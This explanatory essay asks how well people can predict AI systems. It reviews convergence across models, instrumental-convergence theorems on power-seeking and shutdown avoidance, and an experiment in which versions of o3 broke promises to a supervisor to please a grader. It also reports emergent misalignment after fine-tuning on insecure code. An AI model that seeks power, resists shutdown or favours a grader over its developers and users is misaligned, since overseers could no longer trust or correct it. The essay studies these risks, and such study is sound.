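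In tests of the program on one pair of models, using batches of 8,192 texts, 99% of the converted embeddings were closer to the second model's embedding of the same text than to its embedding of any other text in the batch. Using the first model's embeddings unchanged did no better than guessing. The conversion was not exact. The average similarity between the converted embedding and the true one was 0.80, which is an angle of about 37 degrees. The test texts also came from the same collection as the training texts, which makes the task easier. Even so, anyone who understood the first model's embeddings could use this method to learn a good deal about the second's.

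### The same wrong answers

Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so their mistakes are more revealing. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
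|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

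Even models that err independently, though, will agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and models that get it wrong choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two such models will agree with a probability of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 54%. People who got the question wrong might well agree as often, so the table does not show how much of the agreement is specific to AI.

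Agreement between models also varies widely from question to question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some, the models' answers were spread about as widely as random choices would be, and on others all 37 chose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

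Shared errors make a new model easier to predict from older ones, but they also make the older ones less useful for checking it. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### Time is a river

Open-ended requests have no right answer that would lead models to agree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 language models and compared the answers by their embeddings. The average similarity of different models' answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the same company gave identical answers.

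These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, a level the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. Two descriptions of a phone case will use similar words even if they make different points. Jiang's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of their similarity.

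Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. Anyone who knew this could have made a good guess about a sixteenth model's answer, however many minds are possible. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers. The models also differed in how they answered, with five of them giving most of the answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one.

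### One number for many tests

Models also resemble each other in the pattern of their abilities. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, rank AI models. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order. It was almost as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79).

Researchers often summarize such results with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one sum with only positive weights accounted for about half of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75%. *One Capability or Many?*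 (2026) found 79.4% for a set of leading models. The studies used different models and tests, so these figures do not show that models are becoming more alike.

Part of the pattern comes from progress over time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. It considers two explanations for the rest. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but we could predict a model's skill at an unfamiliar task much better in the deep one.

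The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was barely distinguishable from noise, but a colleague immediately recognized it as "Claude". Models that scored high on it, mostly Anthropic's, were good at using computers to carry out tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise finds that one number predicts most scores well but doesn't capture these specialities.

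Even a perfect fit would only describe ability. Two models with the same scores could still behave very differently when nobody is checking, just as two students with the same marks in every subject may want very different things.

### What the weights can show

Two networks that work in the same way may look unrelated when we compare them weight by weight. If we swap two units in a layer, along with all their connections, the network computes exactly the same function with its weights in a different order. A layer of 40 units can be ordered in about 8 × 10^47 ways.

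Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that the weights of trained networks of the same design differ mostly along a few shared directions, often 16 or fewer, even in a layer with millions of weights. They base this on more than 1,200 networks and present it as a pattern that holds regardless of the networks' starting values, tasks or subject matter.

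But most of those networks are closely related. Five hundred are small adaptations of one language model, Mistral-7B, and 50 are fine-tuned versions of another, LLaMA3-8B. About 500 more are image networks. According to the text, they were pretrained from varied starting values, but the list of them is headed "Finetuned Models" and names a single base network. So about 1,050 of the networks seem to come from just three base models. Those with the same base started with the same weights, and a little further training did not move them far.

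The networks that Kaushik and colleagues identify as trained from scratch are nine image classifiers, 20 models of 3D shapes and some of a set of 20 image generators. To test the classifiers, the researchers worked out the shared directions without using one classifier, then rebuilt that classifier from them. Across five such targets, average accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 77.9%. This is much weaker evidence than a shared handful of directions out of millions would be, because the directions describe kernels, the small grids of weights that a classifier slides across an image. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine weights, so nine directions are enough to describe every possible kernel of that size. Many kernels in these classifiers are single weights, which the method reproduces exactly.

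The results for networks fine-tuned from the same original are still useful to anyone who already understands that original. Kaushik and colleagues adapted an image network to new tasks by adjusting about 10,000 numbers along shared directions, instead of all 86 million weights. It scored 90.1% on a test with 100 kinds of object, compared with 92.8% for full training. The gap was larger on a test with flowers, where it scored 90.1%, compared with 98.8% for full training. The bound on prediction errors depends on how much of a mind is new to us, which may be very little for a fine-tuned copy of a familiar network.

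### The same answers by different methods

Networks can also reach the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers as hours add on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Some networks in effect treated the two numbers as angles and added them. Others used the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. For 9 + 5 and 8 + 6, which both come to 2, that point lies towards 7 from the centre. For 1 + 1, which also comes to 2, it lies in the opposite direction, towards 1, so this method has to treat opposite directions as the same answer.

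Small changes in the training settings led networks to different methods. The networks would give identical answers on a test, but someone who had worked out how one of them adds would be wrong to assume another adds the same way. In *Convergent Learning*, an earlier paper from 2015, Li and colleagues compared the representations of image networks that differed only in their random starting values. Some features appeared reliably in every network, while others did not.

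### Five hundred cousins

Today's models are a poor sample of possible minds because many learned from overlapping collections of human writing, use similar designs, and may have learned from one another's output. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and text written by other AIs as possible reasons for the similar answers, though companies keep too much about their training private for anyone to be sure. Similarities among these models tell us very little about possible minds in general, just as finding red hair in nearly all of 500 cousins would tell us very little about people in general.

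Comparing vision models with language models helps somewhat, because pictures and sentences are very different data. But people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, and some of the vision models in the Platonic tests were trained on captioned pictures. A more independent test would compare networks that shared no training data and were trained partly on sources such as weather instruments, which reflect human interests less strongly.

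How much this problem matters depends on what we want to know. Similarities among related models are almost no evidence about every possible mind, but they are much better evidence about the next model from a large laboratory, because that model will probably be related too. Predictions about it become less reliable if the laboratory changes its data or relies much more on rewards, as Pachocki fears.

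### Likeness to each other and likeness to us

AI systems could all resemble one another and still be unlike people, and there is some evidence for this. In a 2025 study cited by Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett gave creative tasks to people and to language models. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were, so the models shared something beyond the task itself.

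Judgements of similarity offer a more direct comparison. For *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Du and colleagues showed AI models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out, as one might with a hammer, a saw and a rabbit. They used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects to work out 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' answers. Many of these dimensions had plain meanings, such as whether an object is an animal or a food. The models' representations were similar to people's in important ways, though not identical.

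This is encouraging, but the objects were everyday things that people have names for. A model could sort hammers and rabbits as we do and still use unfamiliar distinctions when it reads computer code or plans a long task. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothesis that features found in many separately trained networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains, while those peculiar to one network need not. If that is right, researchers could use agreement among models to decide which features to try to understand first. But Pierucci and colleagues warn that two networks could converge on the same distinction even if people have no adequate concept for it.

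## Look for pressures that lead different minds to the same solutions

Today's language models may be alike only because they share ancestors, data or designers. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) asked what would make minds alike if they shared none of these. He expected that we could talk with intelligent aliens, if they wanted to, because they would think in ways we recognize. He gave two reasons, which he called economics and sparseness.

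The economics principle starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. Minsky argues that every intelligence must therefore develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. For example, a scene with 50 features that can each be present or absent has 2^50 possible combinations, or about a quadrillion. A creature that treated each combination as a different thing would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. If it groups some of the features under the symbol "wolf", it can apply what it learned from one wolf to the next.

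According to the sparseness principle, some ideas have no close alternatives that are nearly as simple, so almost any search that begins with simple ideas will find the same ones. Minsky's example is arithmetic. If we try to change it slightly by making 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 has to equal 0 and 4 + 5 has to equal 3. Nobody could use that system to keep track of sheep.

### What the first few thousand machines did

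Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, looked for this effect by writing down Turing machines one after another and studying what they did. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky regarded this as the seed of counting. He thought any different way of counting would be so much more complicated that a mind would probably find the ordinary way first.

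The experiment is good evidence about very small programs. By the counting method of the later survey of five-state machines, there are 10,000 machines with only two states, so a few thousand machines wouldn't cover even those. Evolution and training also don't go through programs in order of size. Arithmetic is unusually rigid, and Minsky only suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals are similar. The experiment doesn't suggest that every mind would arrive at our idea of fairness.

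Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He conceded that they may apply only to minds that still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world, and that we might not understand the concerns of aliens far beyond that stage. Even then, he hoped we could discuss how they keep track of time and space.

### Crows, octopuses and a map with gaps

Many separate lines of animals have evolved ways to solve problems. Chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites, New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and some octopuses carry coconut shells to hide in. The last common ancestor of apes and crows lived about 320 million years ago, and the last ancestor they share with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal. It is very unlikely that either ancestor used tools, so tool use seems to have evolved separately in each line.

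In a 2002 experiment, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put a bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave two captive crows a straight piece of wire. A hook would catch the bucket's handle, but the straight wire was little use. In nine of the ten valid trials, a crow named Betty bent the wire into a hook, usually by wedging one end and pulling on the other, and lifted out the food. Researchers later saw wild-caught crows bending twigs as they made tools, so Betty may have relied partly on an existing habit. Even so, a bird without a mammal's layered cortex solved the problem much as an ape might.

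Apes and crows do share a planet, and they inherited the same kind of nerve cell. An AI system has less in common with either, but animals and machines have converged in some cases. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions that image-recognition networks reliably learn to detect edges. Cells in a cat's visual cortex do this too, presumably because edges are useful to anything that has to tell objects apart in a picture.

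*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) presents three maps of natural and artificial systems. The first covers living systems without brains, the second animals and artificial agents, and the third people working with AI. Each map has crowded regions and large gaps. On the second map, animals are spread widely along a scale of agency, while artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency.

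Agency here means how much a system's own choices affect whether it continues to exist. A mouse that stops looking for food will die, but a chatbot's survival doesn't depend on its answers, and developers can pause, copy and restart it. So the second map partly supports the view that AI is far from every animal, at least on this scale.

A gap may only mean that nothing has reached that region yet. Evolution builds on what already exists, and it favours designs that save energy and suit a particular way of life. Engineers also tend to use familiar materials and methods. Solé and colleagues therefore see much of the empty space on their first map as room for new designs. On the third map, the region for long and flexible conversation with a complex machine was nearly empty until language models arrived, so that gap was not proof that such conversation was impossible.

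Solé and colleagues also think physical limits explain some gaps, but we can't tell which ones from a map. They chose the examples themselves and placed them by comparison rather than measurement, so a crowded region isn't necessarily a probable one.

### What almost any goal requires

Having a goal may itself put pressure on a mind. The thesis of instrumental convergence rests on this argument:

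1. An agent has a final goal that will take some time to achieve.
2. Certain things, such as still existing tomorrow, would improve its chances with almost any such goal.
3. A capable agent will notice this.
4. So capable agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same things along the way.

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro made an early list of goals that different minds would tend to share. The philosopher Gallow summarizes the list in *Instrumental Divergence* as survival, keeping one's desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources. Bostrom has a similar list of five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Omohundro called them "drives", but Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because failing to file would interfere with nearly everything else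 they want.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. Better thinking also isn't always worth the resources it requires. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

### Counting goals in a small tree

Suppose an AI has to choose between two doors. If it goes through the left door, it shuts down. If it goes through the right door, it can choose to make paperclips, calculate digits of pi or tend a garden, and it will then do that forever.

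Suppose a goal is a ranking of these four outcomes from best to worst. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings, and each outcome comes first in six of them. The left door is best for the six goals that put shutdown first, and the right door is best for the other 18, or 75%. If the right door led to 99 activities, it would be best for 99% of the goals.

We can also see this without counting. If we swap shutdown and paperclips in any goal that favours the left door, the new goal favours the right door. Every goal that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right, and the right door also has the goals that put pi or gardening first.

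Turner and colleagues proved theorems that extend this reasoning to much larger environments. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and its goal assigns each state a reward. To say what "most" goals favour, they take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. In the example, rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 0 can go to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Their main theorem says that if one option leads to a larger set of long-run outcomes than another, then, for every set of rewards,

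number of shuffles that favour the larger set ≥ number of shuffles that favour the smaller set

The larger set has to contain a copy of the smaller one, and neither may share states with the remaining outcomes. The agent must also choose perfectly and care only about its average reward over the long run.

They define the power of a position as the reward an agent could get from there, averaged over possible goals. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of three activities is worth 3/4. So the right door gives the agent more power.

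Shutdown is usually a single state that an agent can't leave, so most goals favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in a position where a ghost immediately kills the player if they go left. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, even though hardly any resemble the game's usual scoring.

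But this measure counts every shuffle equally, and developers do not choose goals by shuffling. Suppose 90% of the AIs that people build put shutdown first whenever someone asks for it. Then 90% will go through the left door when asked, although that door is best for only a quarter of the possible goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that this may be hard. They also note that trained systems rarely act optimally in complicated settings, but expect their main conclusions to carry over.

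Even in theory, the action that leads to more power can be worse for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of the goals. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so an action can raise it by helping a few goals a great deal while being slightly worse for the rest.

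### An agent with random desires

Gallow asks how much of the thesis would hold if an agent's desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In his model, every possible history of the world has the same expected appeal to the agent, and is equally likely to appeal more or less than expected. How much the agent wants one history is independent of how much it wants another. Gallow proves that such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

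Even so, he finds that such an agent is biased towards three kinds of choice. First, it favours plans that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to be middling. A sure thing may be exactly what the agent wants or exactly what it doesn't, but the agent can reject a bad one if it has other plans to choose from.

Second, the agent tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between tea and coffee, but could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose tea. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever drink it likes better. It has three outcomes to compare, and two of them involve keeping its desires, so it has a two-thirds chance of preferring to keep them.

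The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later, like the right-hand door. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail.

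He also shows that keeping options open is different from staying alive. Suppose an agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and it gets the same choice after each round it survives, up to a limit of ten rounds. It has 11 plans: stop at once, stop after one round, and so on, up to playing all ten. If each plan is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 10/11 chance that it will play the first round.

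One objection is that Gallow's models leave out the most relevant actions, those that make later actions more effective. Comparing two complete plans can also hide what most of the best plans have in common. Suppose an AI starts with the number 0 and has three moves. Each move can raise the number by 1, lower it by 1 or leave it alone. If the AI instead spends its first move building a machine, each of the other two can change the number by 10.

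Without the machine, it can finish on any whole number from −3 to 3. With it, it can finish on −20, −10, 0, 10 or 20. Suppose its goal is to get as close as possible to a whole-number target from −20 to 20, with all 41 targets equally likely. Building the machine is better for the 28 targets at least 7 away from zero. It is worse for the 12 nonzero targets closer than that, and makes no difference if the target is 0.

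Now suppose the AI values each final number independently, as in Gallow's model. Of the 11 numbers it can reach, six are possible only without the machine, four only with it, and 0 either way. Building the machine is now the less likely choice, even though the available actions are the same.

The two answers differ because, in the first case, 20 is nearly as good as 17 for an AI whose goal is 17. Gallow's assumption of independence rules out goals like that. For many goals that people give to machines, such as delivering a parcel close to noon or keeping a room near 20 degrees, a close result is nearly as good as an exact one, so I expect the pressure towards better tools to be stronger in practice than in his model. The pressure still depends on the situation, since a heater that can already keep a room at 20 degrees gains little from more power.

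### More than none, or more than enough

The philosopher Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that an action helps a goal only in comparison with some other action. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

where P(G | A) is the probability of achieving G after doing A. Almost any goal is more likely to succeed with enormous resources than with none, but agents will rarely face that choice. It would be more worrying if almost any goal were more likely to succeed with enormous resources than with moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

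Sharadin compares the argument to a warning about a man named Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he will do better by eating people than by eating poison. This gives us no reason to fear Brett unless people and poison are the only things he can eat.

Bostrom had described an AI for which moderate resources are never quite enough. Its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it could use extra resources to count them again. If each count has an independent 1% chance of missing a mistake, two counts leave a chance of one in 10,000 and three leave one in a million. The AI would keep counting as long as this had no downside and it had nothing better to do. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an agent would keep using resources for such tiny gains. A person would soon stop, but a machine built only to maximize its chance of success might not.

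Where these pressures do apply, they can make an AI predictable without making it friendly. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It would cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits, and destroy them if that would produce more. But we could predict its intermediate aims better than its methods, because it might think of plans that would never occur to us. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess champion can predict that the champion will protect the king, but not the moves the champion will use to win.

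### Siding with the grader

Training can also push different models towards the same strategy. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could score well by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two strategies look identical whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

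To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. They used training because the model might have disbelieved the claims or recognized a test if the claims had only been in the prompt. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job.

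They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gaps are more informative than the separate percentages because both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises than usual, perhaps because they contained so much about honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, on matters as trivial as whether to use double quotation marks. Later versions favored the grader over users or developers more than earlier ones did, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two other authorities,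 such as users and developers, against each other.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that pleasing the grader spreads because it works in many different environments. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues provide a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

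An example with invented numbers shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use a trick that works in only one environment as to figure out what the grader wants, which works in all of them. Each training episode multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in it by 1.01. After 1,000 episodes in one environment, both weights have grown equally, so the trick is still 1,000 times as likely. If the 1,000 episodes are instead spread evenly over 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick's weight grows for only ten episodes, by about 10%. The weight of figuring out what the grader wants grows for all 1,000, by a factor of about 21,000, which makes that strategy about 19 times as likely as the local trick in each environment.

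In the toy model too, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. But a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore strengthen useful general skills as well, and we can't predict from variety alone which general strategy will gain most.

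*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked several patterns of activity inside a language model as it was trained on mathematics problems. Whether a pattern went with correct answers at the start was associated with the direction in which training shifted it, though the size of the shift varied. A habit might therefore spread because it happens to accompany success, even if it does nothing to produce it.

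Training does not always produce reward-seeking, either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the amount of training, its variety or something else.

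When a model does seek reward, knowing what it believes about the grader helps us predict what it will do. The late version of o3 broke a promise 87% of the time or 9% of the time, depending on that belief. But this knowledge is much less useful when the model thinks nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues warn that nothing then ties its behaviour to what its developers want, and that a model that pleased graders only to avoid being changed would have no reason to keep doing so.

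## Test how well people can predict an actual system

Anyone who knew what the late version of o3 believed about its grader could have predicted many of its choices. People can check forecasts like this one without settling how many minds are possible. A fair check has four steps:

1. Choose exact prediction (specific actions) or coarse prediction (outcomes, tendencies or error rates).
2. Write the forecast down as a probability before looking at what the system does.
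3. Compare the forecast's score with that of a simple baseline.
4. Repeat the check on tasks unlike those the forecaster has already seen.

Writing the forecast down first matters because almost any behaviour can seem obvious afterwards. Forecasts should also be compared with a baseline, since some succeed without any insight. If a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, someone who predicts success every time will be right 80% of the time without reading the questions.

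The Brier score allows a fairer comparison. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Predicting certain success for every question scores 0.20, and giving every question an 80% chance scores 0.16. Suppose a third forecaster gives 80 easy-looking questions a 95% chance and the other 20 a 20% chance. If the chatbot gets 76 of the first group and 4 of the second right, this forecaster scores 0.07, which shows real knowledge of the chatbot, at least on these questions. If the same forecaster does no better than the baseline on a new subject, that knowledge doesn't extend to the new subject.

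### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers a proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. A person who could predict its decisions could also make them, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The proof refutes anyone who claims to foresee every decision without help. But it shows only that they must get at least one wrong. Someone who foresaw 999 decisions in every 1,000 would not contradict it, though the one they missed might be the one that mattered.

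The proof also assumes that whoever can predict a decision is clever enough to have made it. A hospital receptionist who has seen a surgeon's diary can predict which patients the surgeon will operate on tomorrow, but couldn't have worked out who needed surgery. Similarly, a developer can run a copy of an AI to find out what it will do, without becoming any smarter. One could reply that the developer and the copy together are as smart as the AI. That reply saves the proof, but the proof then no longer rules out prediction by people with computers.

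Being smarter is also no advantage in a simple enough game. A superintelligence can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. Conversely, an AI doesn't have to be smarter than people to surprise them. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital entry on how a less competent AI could still be unpredictable if it searched among options that people find hard to handle. His proof doesn't cover such an AI, though some of today's systems may be more like it than like a superintelligence.

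Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but that people can still build safer AI because they can predict some things about their designs. The claim of impossibility doesn't follow from the proof, because people can sometimes guarantee a result without foreseeing the steps. For example, if the software rejects illegal moves, people can know that a chess program will play only legal ones without predicting which. A check for "does no harm" is much harder to write.

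### The moves and the result

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge came across the same problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it. *Vinge's Principle*, a reference entry named after him, states that in any activity too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it does by making those moves yourself.

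The result of a game is different. Chess ratings give the stronger player an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the gap between the two ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.50. For the stronger player it rises to 0.76 with a gap of 200 points, 0.91 with a gap of 400, and 0.99 with a gap of 800. So a player rated 800 points below the opponent can forecast the result with great confidence, while having little idea which moves will bring it about.

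*Vingean uncertainty*, a companion entry, uses an imaginary opponent to show that predicting a player's moves is different from predicting who will win. Suppose we write down a probability for each move that the chess program Deep Blue might make, and a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. We are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet we expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move we thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move is probably good for a reason we missed.

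Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. In chess, that is reasonable for the moves, but a wider gap makes the result easier to predict.

However, this confidence depends on knowing what the stronger player wants. If there were a 10% chance that a gambler had paid the stronger player to lose, and a bribed player would certainly lose, the expected score at a gap of 800 points would fall from 0.99 to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. A wider gap could never raise it above 0.90, because more skill doesn't reduce the doubt about the player's goal. Deep Blue's programmers built in the goal of winning, but developers who train a language model with rewards can't be nearly as sure what it will try to do, especially in situations unlike its training.

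### Forecasting success one question at a time

People most often want to know whether a language model will get their question right. An average score doesn't tell them much. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but using that score as a prediction gives the easiest question the same 79.8% chance as the hardest.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) found a way to make a separate forecast for each question. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question requires, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or an understanding of other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for arithmetic. They had a language model apply the rubrics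 to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and added a measure of how hard each answer is to guess.

They then tested 15 language models. In the simplest version of the idea, we predict that a model will fail a question if its ability on any scale is lower than the question demands. For example, if a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we predict failure because the model falls short on the second scale. For their main results, the researchers used a standard statistical method to estimate how the demands affected each model's chance of success, based on questions the model had already answered.

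They scored the forecasts by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, as does giving every question the model's average. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones. The last column shows how far the stated probabilities were from the actual success rates.

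| Questions forecast | AUROC | Average error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The forecasts got worse as the questions became less familiar, but stayed far better than the baseline. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to forecast success from the text of each question. It did as well as the rubric-based method on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new ones. It also took 300 hours of computing for each model under test, compared with four seconds for the rubric-based method.

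More capable models were not simply harder to predict. On familiar tasks, predictions for Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, had an AUROC of 0.79. GPT-4o, which got 71% right, was the most predictable model, with an AUROC of 0.88. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model, was 0.85. These results don't conflict with Vinge's principle, because the predictions were about whether the models would succeed, not what they would write.

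Predictions may be less reliable for newer systems. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues think the main problem is that their collection has gaps and too few extremely difficult questions, and that a better collection would help. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. The strongest model they tested was o1.

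Still, people can understand all 19 measures, and the researchers report that six of them predict nearly as well as the full set. Ordinary human ideas about what makes a question hard can therefore predict much of where these networks fail. The forecasts don't cover how a model will behave when it fails, or whether it will use an ability as its developers want.

### What insecure code did to a chatbot

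Forecasts of how training will change a model's conduct have done much worse. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), people expect training on a narrow task to affect little beyond that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model also began to talk about harming humans, and researchers now call this kind of spread to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment.

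According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. Both results fit the persona selection model.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, and misalignment rose on all six benchmarks, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models with narrow training in medicine, finance or sports. The models each answered 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

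Some details would also have been hard to guess. Wang and colleagues trained models on two kinds of bad advice. One was often cartoonishly wrong, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, and the other was subtly wrong and more technical. The subtle advice led to slightly more misalignment, although one might expect the blatant advice to do more damage.

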